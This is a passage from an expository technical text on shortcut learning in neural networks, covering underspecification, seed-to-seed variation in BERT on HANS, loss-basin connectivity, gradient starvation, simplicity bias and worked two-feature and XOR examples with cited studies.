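The weights $a$ turn each input $x_i$ into a single number, $z_i = a\cdot x_i$, and almost any choice of $a$ makes these numbers all different. We can sort the inputs by $z_i$ and place one threshold $b_j$ just below each, so that $b_1 < z_1 < b_2 < z_2$ and so on. Unit $j$ is then active only for input $j$ and the ones after it. This lets us choose $w_1$ to give the first input its label, then $w_2$ to give the second its label without changing the output for the first, and continue through the remaining inputs.

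Networks that could express only fairly simple rules would have failed to fit the random labels, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out. These results therefore ruled out the explanation that networks work on new data because, despite their size, they are limited to simple rules, which are unlikely to fit many examples by luck. Regularisation, a set of techniques that discourage overly complicated solutions, does not explain their success either. The convolutional network scored 89.05% on new photographs with two common regularisers and still scored 85.75% with neither.

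Both networks in the table fitted the true labels perfectly, but one classified new photographs correctly far more often. They had the same training data, so the difference must come from inductive bias. However, a developer would notice this difference at once because it appears on an i.i.d. test.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on an i.i.d. test, which uses held-out data from the training distribution. The pipeline consists of the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

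One of their examples is a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. In the model, an infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. Values of $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. The two fits look identical in the first weeks, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. Gradient descent can return either one, depending on the values it started from.

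D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the best possible i.i.d. score requires the shortcut. One skin cancer network, for instance, relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected a doctor's judgement, which may have rested on information not in the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Networks from the same pipeline should all have the same flaw if structural failure is the whole problem, but different flaws if the pipeline is underspecified.

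To find out, the researchers trained the same model repeatedly, usually changing only the random seed. This number determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then compared the trained models on stress tests, which check for specific behaviours that an i.i.d. test does not measure.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy on the ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. Accuracy varied less between copies under other kinds of damage, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points when the brightness was changed. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the damaged ones.

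The language experiment comes closer to shortcuts in the usual sense. The researchers pretrained BERT, a language model, five times on unlabelled text, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for many other occupations. The difference between the two ratings had a correlation of only 0.3 with the actual share of women in each occupation in some models, but 0.7 in others. Models that relied more on gender were hardly more accurate, so the task did not require the shortcut.

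A third case study used hospital records from 703,782 patients to predict acute kidney injury. Fifteen networks that differed in their random seed or type of unit all scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main measure. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests irrelevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out, because the networks had relied to different degrees on when and how staff order tests. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary test data.

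The evidence from a network for skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of the network seemed to differ in how well they did on different skin types, but for most skin types the differences were no larger than small samples would produce by chance.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI and tested every copy on HANS, the test set on which a known shortcut, word overlap between two sentences, is misleading. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that produces the label.

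On MultiNLI's held-out examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. On HANS they differed widely, but only on some kinds of sentence.

| Sentences where the overlap rule fails | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped (The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor) | 0% | 19% | 66% |
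| Extra phrase (The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager) | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive (The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor) | 0% | 1% | 4% |

With about 1,000 examples of each kind, luck in the choice of test sentences cannot explain a range from 0% to 66%. Over all sentences where the word-overlap rule fails, the 100 copies' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, so even the best copies did only a little better than guessing. Accuracy in the original HANS study was 16%. A researcher who trained only one copy could have reached very different conclusions about BERT, depending on which copy it was.

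McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that a network with weak inductive biases is equally likely to reach, so small random differences between runs determine where training ends up. This explains the results on swapped sentences better than those on passives, where all 100 copies failed. On passives, the training data, pretraining and architecture together pushed every run towards the same wrong answer, and the seed made almost no difference.

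Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have solved the problem, because the scores were too close together and small differences between them may mean very little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task. The top 15% of runs on one set of held-out examples did only 0.09% better than average on another. For the larger version of BERT, whose fine-tuning was less stable, the differences between runs were mostly real.

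### Separate regions of the loss surface

If different copies sit at different low points, the loss should rise somewhere between them. The loss depends on all the weights, so one can picture it as a landscape in which every possible setting of the weights is a place and the loss is its height. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, explored this landscape with the same 100 copies of BERT. They took two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, blended the weights in varying proportions, and measured the loss of each blend. The height of the barrier between the copies is

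$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\big(\alpha L(\theta_A)+(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

The subtracted part is the height a straight slope between the two ends would have. If the result is close to zero, the two copies lie in the same valley, or "basin".

The researchers first compared the five copies that did best on HANS's word-overlap sentences with the five that did worst. Blends of a good and a bad copy crossed a barrier, but blends of two good copies or two bad ones did not. The researchers then grouped all the copies by the barriers between them, using only the loss on ordinary MultiNLI examples, and found two main groups. A copy's group predicted its score on the word-overlap sentences much better than the sharpness of its low point did. Some researchers associate sharpness with poor generalisation.

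Neither basin holds the intended solution. Copies in the smaller basin behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Copies in the larger basin took grammar into account but tended to use another HANS shortcut, the one based on complete phrases.

Longer training did not generally move a model out of the wrong basin. Juneja and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning on a second task, which was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Some models near the border between the groups moved towards the better one, but those near the middle of either group became more entrenched in it.

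A barrier can separate two models that follow the same rules. The units in a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their weights gives a network that behaves identically but sits elsewhere in the landscape, perhaps across a barrier. Juneja and colleagues looked for such reorderings and found none that would line up their copies better. Later work, which *BUMP* (2026) summarises, considered a wider class of these symmetries and in 2025 connected separately trained transformers (the type of network to which BERT belongs) without barriers for the first time. A wider search might therefore lower the barriers between the copies of BERT as well, but their HANS scores would still differ, because a symmetry leaves a network's answers unchanged.

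### What bias settles and what chance settles

When many rules fit the training data perfectly, inductive bias makes a network far more likely to learn some of them than others. Where the bias doesn't strongly favour one rule, the random seed determines which one the network learns. In the copies of BERT, bias accounts for the failure on passives, and chance accounts for much of the variation among them on swapped sentences. The next section covers the bias of gradient descent towards simple rules.

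Very little randomness is enough for training runs to reach different solutions. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying only the starting weights or only the order of the data changed the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights nearly as much as varying both. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

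McCoy and colleagues propose two remedies: stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. In the star-and-moon example, a stronger inductive bias would favour rules about shape before training begins, and broader training data would include a blue star on the right.

### Variation between runs of larger models

Most of these results come from BERT and image classifiers, which are small by current standards. Training large models repeatedly is expensive, but several groups have now done it at moderate sizes and found that overall scores are fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy on standard questions was consistent across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives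 Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs at 3 billion weights averaged 54.0%, 54.3% and 54.5% on a set of benchmarks.

Runs with equal scores can still give different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured how often two runs chose the same option and found agreement of only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that some of these models assign to the next word. Early in training, the runs grew less alike even as all of them improved. Later, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Predictions of rare words varied most between runs.

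A model's size also affects how likely it is to learn a skill at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained each 80 times on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights fell into two clusters, one where the model failed to produce a valid answer and one where it did at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion weights, every run relearned the multiple-choice format, but the runs also split into two clusters when the training data contained fewer multiple-choice questions.

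The gap between i.i.d. and o.o.d. results persists in some larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with about 2 billion weights six times on 460 hours of clear, read-aloud English. Its error rate on held-out recordings of the same kind varied by 0.04 percentage points between runs. On Common Voice, a more varied set of recordings, it varied by 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the clear recordings did worst. For a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned three times, the figures were 0.06 and 2.66 points. Training on more, and more varied, recordings reduced the effect of the random seed on differences in error rates between groups of speakers but did not eliminate it.

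The experiment with the most runs used a small, artificial setting. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 six-layer transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned every model to work out angles, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on examples that mixed the two. Each model's best accuracy on the mixed examples was between 7% and 50%, although the typical model got 89% right on new examples of the kind it was fine-tuned on. Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of generalisation, since only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

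Reinforcement learning adds more randomness because the model learns from answers it samples during training. In *Why2Speak* (2026), results differed more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards, and one measured effect was positive in two runs and negative in a third.

There is little evidence of this kind for the largest models. The biggest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention has ten models with 7 billion weights each, and their intermediate versions are not public. D'Amour and colleagues advise treating a stress test result as a fact about one trained model, not about its architecture or training method.

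## Why does training so often settle on the shortcut?

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the change would reduce the loss at that moment. A feature that is large, frequent or easy to compute reduces the loss quickly, so a network usually learns it first. Once that feature gives the right answer on most training examples, little loss remains to drive further learning. A model with only two weights can show this effect and when training eventually corrects it.

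### Two features and two weights

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature always has the right sign but is small, $x_c = 0.1y$. The shortcut feature $x_s$ has size 1, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 10%, where the shortcut points to the wrong answer, are the minority group. Logistic regression, which amounts to a neural network without hidden layers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the sum. Its margin on an example is

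$$m = y\,(w_s x_s + w_c x_c),$$

which is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. The cross-entropy loss is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and each step of gradient descent increases weight $w_j$ in proportion to the average of

$$\frac{y\,x_j}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Both weights start at zero, so $1/(1+e^m)$ is one half for every example. The first gradient is $\tfrac12(0.9-0.1)=0.4$ for the shortcut weight and $\tfrac12\times 0.1=0.05$ for the core weight. With a learning rate of 1, the shortcut weight reaches 2 after about 20 steps. By then $1/(1+e^m)$ has fallen to about 0.12 on the majority and risen to about 0.88 on the minority, so the core gradient is only

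$$0.1\,(0.9\times 0.12 + 0.1\times 0.88)\approx 0.02.$$

The core weight is about 0.5 at this point, so the core feature contributes 0.05 to the sum and the shortcut contributes 2. The model therefore misclassifies every example in the minority group.

In this example the model does recover, though slowly. The shortcut weight stalls a little above 2, because the minority examples push it down about as hard as the majority examples push it up. Without the core feature, it would stop at $\ln 9\approx 2.2$. The core weight keeps growing because the core feature helps with both groups. After roughly 1,000 steps, the core weight exceeds the shortcut weight, and training accuracy rises from 90% to 100%. With unlimited training, the model comes to rely on the core feature almost entirely.

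If the shortcut is right on every training example, recovery never starts. The two gradients stay in the ratio 10 to 1, and so do the weights. Both weights grow without limit, but their direction is that of the maximum-margin solution, the shortest set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. (Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on this loss approaches that direction whenever a linear rule can classify all the training data.) Here it means minimising $w_s^2+w_c^2$ subject to $w_s+0.1w_c\ge 1$, which gives

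$$w_s=\frac{1}{1.01}\approx 0.99,\qquad w_c=\frac{0.1}{1.01}\approx 0.099.$$

Training accuracy is 100%. When the shortcut is reversed, every margin becomes about $-0.98$ and accuracy falls to 0%, even though the core feature still indicates the correct label.

### Gradient starvation

The falling core gradient in this example is an instance of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how the most frequent features in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea from frequency to a feature's overall strength. They analysed very wide networks using the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats the output as linear in the weights throughout training. They proved that if two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples, increasing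 the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. This result applies at the end of training, with a small penalty on large weights, so the weaker feature is not just learned later.

A small change in the data can make a network take the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the crescents just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, several standard regularisers and a different optimiser made no difference.

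They also repeat a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network trained on the book could learn chess or just follow the arrows, which is simpler. In their view, learning the arrows is harmful only because it removes the incentive to learn chess, although the book contains everything the network needs to do so.

The evidence from photographs comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Only 1,387 of its 162,000 training images show blond men, so gender is a shortcut for telling blond hair from dark. A standard network classified 94.6% of test images correctly, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was 40.4%. Changing only the loss raised this to 83.2%, so the photographs must have contained information about hair colour that ordinary training had left unused.

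Their Colored MNIST test is less convincing evidence of starvation. The task is to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the digits' colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. A standard network scored 23.7% on images where colour usually indicated the wrong label, while one trained on grey images scored 73.0%. But the dataset's designers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. Any learner that maximised its i.i.d. score would have relied on colour, with or without starvation.

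### Simple features first

Like size and frequency, simplicity can give a feature an advantage. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's complexity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use that feature as well as possible. Their simplest feature needed one piece, with negative examples below it and positive examples above. For the complex features, positive and negative examples alternated in five or seven bands.

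When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest one. Shuffling that feature between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could use the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers reached 100% accuracy by using the digit and ignoring the vehicle, although one of them could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

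Simplicity bias can lower accuracy even on i.i.d. test data. In one dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature allowed 100%. Six fully connected networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they must have memorised many of the training examples that the simple feature gets wrong.

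Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Its weights on the simple feature grow quickly, while its weights on a three-band feature barely move from their starting values. But their experiments used data built to have clearly separate simple and complex features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, say earlier studies used such semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature, and they offer a rigorous one for networks with one hidden layer. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides more natural evidence from tasks that depend on texture. Networks often relied on a few coarse patterns in the images, although the many fine-grained ones predicted the label better.

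### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) combines these observations by describing each feature in terms of its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. Availability depends on the feature's size, how often it is repeated and how much computation it takes to recover.

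Researchers generated data in which they could set a feature's reliability and size separately, then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier would. In one experiment, the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so even more. In another experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. A standard network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, are such common shortcuts.

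Hermann and colleagues tested this idea on Waterbirds, where the network has to classify the bird and ignore the background. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat.

Their theory covers wide networks with one hidden layer and gives a simple rule for which of two features dominates. Let $a_i$ be the availability of feature $i$, and let $\mu_i$ measure how far apart the two classes lie on it, which increases with predictivity. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

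$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2.$$

A network can therefore favor a less predictive feature if that feature is available enough. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so the rule gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size in a real network.

For linear models, their theory predicts no such bias, and their experiments found very little. The two-feature calculation, where a linear model learned the larger feature first, gave a different result because its data were different. In their data, both features were noisy, so no linear rule could fit every training example and the loss had a single lowest point. Making a feature ten times larger then makes its best weight ten times smaller, so the feature's size no longer matters once training is complete. When a linear rule can fit every example, the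 loss has no lowest point, and the direction of the weights depends on margins and therefore on size.

The two properties are also not fully independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the true label rose.

### Memorising the exceptions

In many real tasks, as in the first version of the two-feature example, the core feature is always right and the shortcut sometimes fails. According to the calculation, a model trained on such a task should eventually use the core feature. Real models often don't, because they can instead use accidental details to memorise the examples where the shortcut fails.

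We can include this in the example by giving each training example a private feature of size 1 that is zero in all the others. Suppose there are 100 examples, ten of them in the minority group. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 10, whose square is 100. Using the shortcut takes a weight of 1, plus a weight of 2 on each minority example's private feature to raise that example's margin from $-1$ to $+1$. The squares of these weights add up to $1+10\times 4=41$. The maximum-margin solution, which minimises the sum of squared weights, mixes the two strategies but relies more on the shortcut.

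| Training data | Shortcut's contribution to the margin | Core feature's contribution | New examples with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut always right, no private features | 0.99 | 0.01 | all wrong |
| Shortcut 90% right, no private features | 0 | 1 | all right |
| Shortcut 90% right, private features, 100 examples | 0.58 | 0.27 | all wrong |
| Shortcut 90% right, private features, 1,000 examples | 0.17 | 0.78 | all right |

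All four solutions classify every training example correctly. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut strategy would have to memorise 100 exceptions at a cost of 401, so the core feature becomes the lower-cost choice. The outcome in this example therefore depends on the number of exceptions as well as their share of the data.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed the problem with a less artificial kind of noise. They trained a linear model on a core feature that was always right, a shortcut ten times as large that was right 90% of the time, and 298 features of random noise. The model fitted all 1,000 training examples. On new data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It correctly classified about 90% of the new examples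 where the shortcut was right, but only about 30% of those where it was wrong.

The maximum-margin solution provably depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority group is small enough, the shortcut large enough and the noise features numerous enough. The model can memorise the minority examples by building weights from their noise. With $d$ features, these weights raise the minority's margins in proportion to $d$ but disturb the other margins only in proportion to $\sqrt d$.

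Puli and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin is the wrong bias for tasks like these, and that a loss favouring equal margins on all examples would be better. Using the shortcut raises the margin on examples where it is right and lowers it on the minority where it is wrong, so a model with equal margins cannot use it. This remedy requires at least some minority examples, because if the shortcut is always right in training, a rule that uses only the shortcut also gives equal margins.

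A model with more weights can memorise more easily. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, weighting the examples so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its error on new images was 25.6% for the group it did worst on. Networks wide enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower. The pattern was the same on Waterbirds, where a small model had the lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, and models that fitted all the training data had at least 42.4%. Without the weighting, both small and large models did badly on the worst group.

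Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards memorising as few examples as possible. A small model cannot memorise the minority group, so it has to use the core feature when those examples carry extra weight. A large model can use the shortcut and memorise the minority examples. If the core feature is noisy, relying on it may require more memorising than using the shortcut, because the model has to memorise every example where the noise hides the right answer.

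In simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only when the majority was large and the shortcut was clearer than the core feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better. The accompanying theorem covers a more extreme case, with at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority one. Under its conditions, a sufficiently large linear model is wrong on at least two thirds of new examples in the worst group. The problem doesn't require extra size, however, since the model Puli and colleagues trained had fewer weights than training examples.

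### A shortcut that hides a harder rule

Most of these proofs concern linear models or networks that behave almost linearly. Such models cannot build new features during training, which is a large part of what neural networks do. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a network that can build new features. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and training updates both of its layers together, using a fresh batch of examples at each step.

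Each input is a list of $d$ signs, $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends only on the first two, and is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are the same. This function is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and can be written $y=-x_1x_2$. Neither sign is any use alone, because each is $+1$ half the time whatever the label. The shortcut is the third sign, which equals the label with probability $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the minority group's share of the data. The remaining signs are random. Four hidden units are enough for the intended solution, which is

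$$f(x)=\tfrac12\big(|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|\big).$$

A network only has to copy one sign to use the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that training then goes through three phases.

| Phase | Approximate number of steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | $\sqrt{\log d/d}\,/\,\eta$ | In every hidden unit, the weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. |
| Ib | $\log\log d\,/\,\eta$ | The shortcut weights grow exponentially until the network's answers depend on the shortcut alone. |
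| II | $\big(\tfrac{\log d}{\log\log d}+\log\tfrac1\theta\big)/\eta$ | The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the weights for the XOR signal remain close to their starting size. |

During the first two phases, the signal and the shortcut both grow exponentially, and the shortcut does not yet suppress the signal. But the shortcut has a head start because it correlates with the label from the first step, so the gradient increases its weight directly. A unit can pick up the XOR signal only by amplifying whatever slight sensitivity to the right combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ it had by chance, so the signal's initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

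Suppression begins in phase II. Let $\bar\gamma$ be the average margin that the shortcut gives the majority examples. The shortcut weight $w$ then changes at each step by about

$$\eta\,w\left(1-\lambda-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right),$$

while the growth of the signal shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\bar\gamma}$. This is gradient starvation again, now in a network that learns its own features.

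By the theorem, the network's accuracy after phase II is, with high probability, at least $1-d^{-C}$ on majority examples and at most $d^{-C}$ on minority ones, for some constant $C$. As the number of inputs, $d$, grows, these bounds approach 100% and 0%. By the end of phase II, the network has seen roughly as many examples as Margalit Glasgow had proved sufficient for learning XOR without a shortcut. The shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning something it would otherwise have learned from the same amount of data.

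The proof assumes an extreme correlation, in which the minority's share $\lambda$ is much smaller than $1/\log d$ and so must shrink to zero as the number of inputs grows. Only phase II needs this assumption. If the share is fixed, the formula above implies that the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. For a 10% minority this is $\ln 9$, the same value as in the two-feature calculation.

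The outcome after that is less certain. In simulations with a large enough minority, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and several hidden units learned the XOR signal around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, though some units still computed the shortcut while others computed the signal. In a simulation with 100 inputs and a 10% minority, however, the shortcut remained dominant through phase II.

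For an idealised single unit that already relies on the shortcut, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the signal grows exponentially at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The rate is about 0.40 for a 10% minority, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%, so recovery becomes much slower as exceptions become rarer. Whether a whole network behaves this way is still unproved.

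*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for late recovery. Once the shortcut fits the majority examples, they contribute little to the gradient, so the minority examples have relatively more influence. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome simplicity bias. The same shift occurs in the two-feature example, where the minority's share of the core gradient rises from 10% at the start to about 45% once the shortcut weight reaches 2.

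How each training step samples the data may also matter. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on Colored MNIST learned colour first and later relied mainly on the digit. Smaller batches, which make each step noisier, reduced the shortcut bias, while adding noise to the images increased it. They predict from theory that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut and that small batches favour the core feature, assuming that the network contains separate parts for the two features. The XOR simulations partly support this assumption, but only when the minority group is large enough.

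### Why the same bias helps networks generalise

A learner with no bias, towards simplicity or anything else, could not generalise, because the rules that fit a training set are evenly split between the possible outputs for every new input.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argue that networks work because they are strongly biased towards simple rules. They studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which can express almost all of the $2^{128}$ possible functions between them. They set its weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and recorded which function resulted each time.

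If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$, but a few came up repeatedly. The curve that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to the frequencies gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their outputs briefly. Once trained, the network generalised well if the target function was simple and poorly if it was complex.

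The bias towards simple functions exists before training, so gradient descent cannot be its only source. One explanation is that simple functions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complex ones, so almost any search is likely to end at a simple one. Training adds further preferences, through gradient starvation and margins, so the overall bias towards simple functions does not determine which of two fairly simple features a network will use.

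Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, examined how strong the bias toward simple functions has to be. The number of possible functions grows exponentially with complexity, so a weak bias would be outweighed by the number of complex functions. They found that the bias of ordinary networks exactly cancels this growth. They could weaken the bias by starting networks with larger weights. The study's 2023 preprint reports that these networks still favoured simple functions, but not enough to generalise well on simple targets.

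This argument explains success on i.i.d. tests and is compatible with shortcut learning. Real data usually have structure, so a simple rule that fits many examples is likely to fit more from the same source, but the argument doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a class of regression models that relying on a spurious correlation can lower the error on data from the training distribution. Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation is useful when the dominant feature also works on the test data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker and less reliable features.

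The simple rule is therefore the intended one when no simpler cue fits the training data about as well. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes this more precise by treating learning as compression. The best rule minimises the combined length of two descriptions, one of the rule and one of the labels given the rule. A shortcut is short to describe but leaves exceptions to list. If it is right 90% of the time, listing them takes about 0.47 bits per training example. Suppose the intended rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than the shortcut but has no exceptions. The shortcut then gives the shorter total up to about 2,100 examples, after which the intended rule does. With a shortcut that is right 99% of the time, the switch comes at about 12,400 examples. If the shortcut has no exceptions, its total stays shorter however many examples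 there are.

More data can also do harm. With enough examples, describing a complicated cue becomes worthwhile even if it improves predictions only slightly in the training environment and is unreliable elsewhere. Marty and colleagues find that limiting the data can protect against such cues. They report that networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

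What counts as simple also depends on the network. In the star-and-moon experiment, location was an easy cue for the fully connected network but not for the convolutional one.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts that favouring simple solutions is sensible in general, but argues that we should be suspicious when a very simple model appears to solve a problem engineers have worked on for decades. Such a model is probably using a shortcut, even if it does well on held-out data.

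## Can networks with identical outputs have different internal representations?

The 100 copies of BERT had learned different decision rules and could be distinguished with HANS, an o.o.d. test. A separate claim is that two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside. Such networks follow the same decision rule, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. If that rule is the intended one, neither network has learned a shortcut.

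A very small function is enough to show that this can happen. Suppose a network draws a face along a single line, with $x$ running from $-1$ on the left to $1$ on the right. Let $g(u)=\max(0,\,1-4|u|)$ be a spot of ink that is darkest at $u=0$ and fades out a quarter of a unit away. Here are two ways to draw a pair of eyes:

$$f_1(x)=g(|x|-c),\qquad f_2(x)=g(x-a)+g(x+b).$$

When $a=b=c=0.5$, the two formulas give the same output for every $x$. The first specifies an eye once and uses it on both sides, while the second specifies each eye separately. Raising $c$ to 0.6 in the first formula moves both eyes outwards, but raising $a$ to 0.6 in the second moves only the right one.

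Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks trained towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tend to develop "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if it splits one concept into several disconnected mechanisms that do the same job, as $f_2$ does with the eyes. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, for example if a weight that changes a person's hair colour also changes the leaves in the background. A "unified factored" representation, by contrast, has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps unrelated ones apart. They contrast their fractured entangled representation hypothesis with "representational optimism", the usually unstated belief that good representations develop by themselves as models and datasets grow.

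### Breeding a skull

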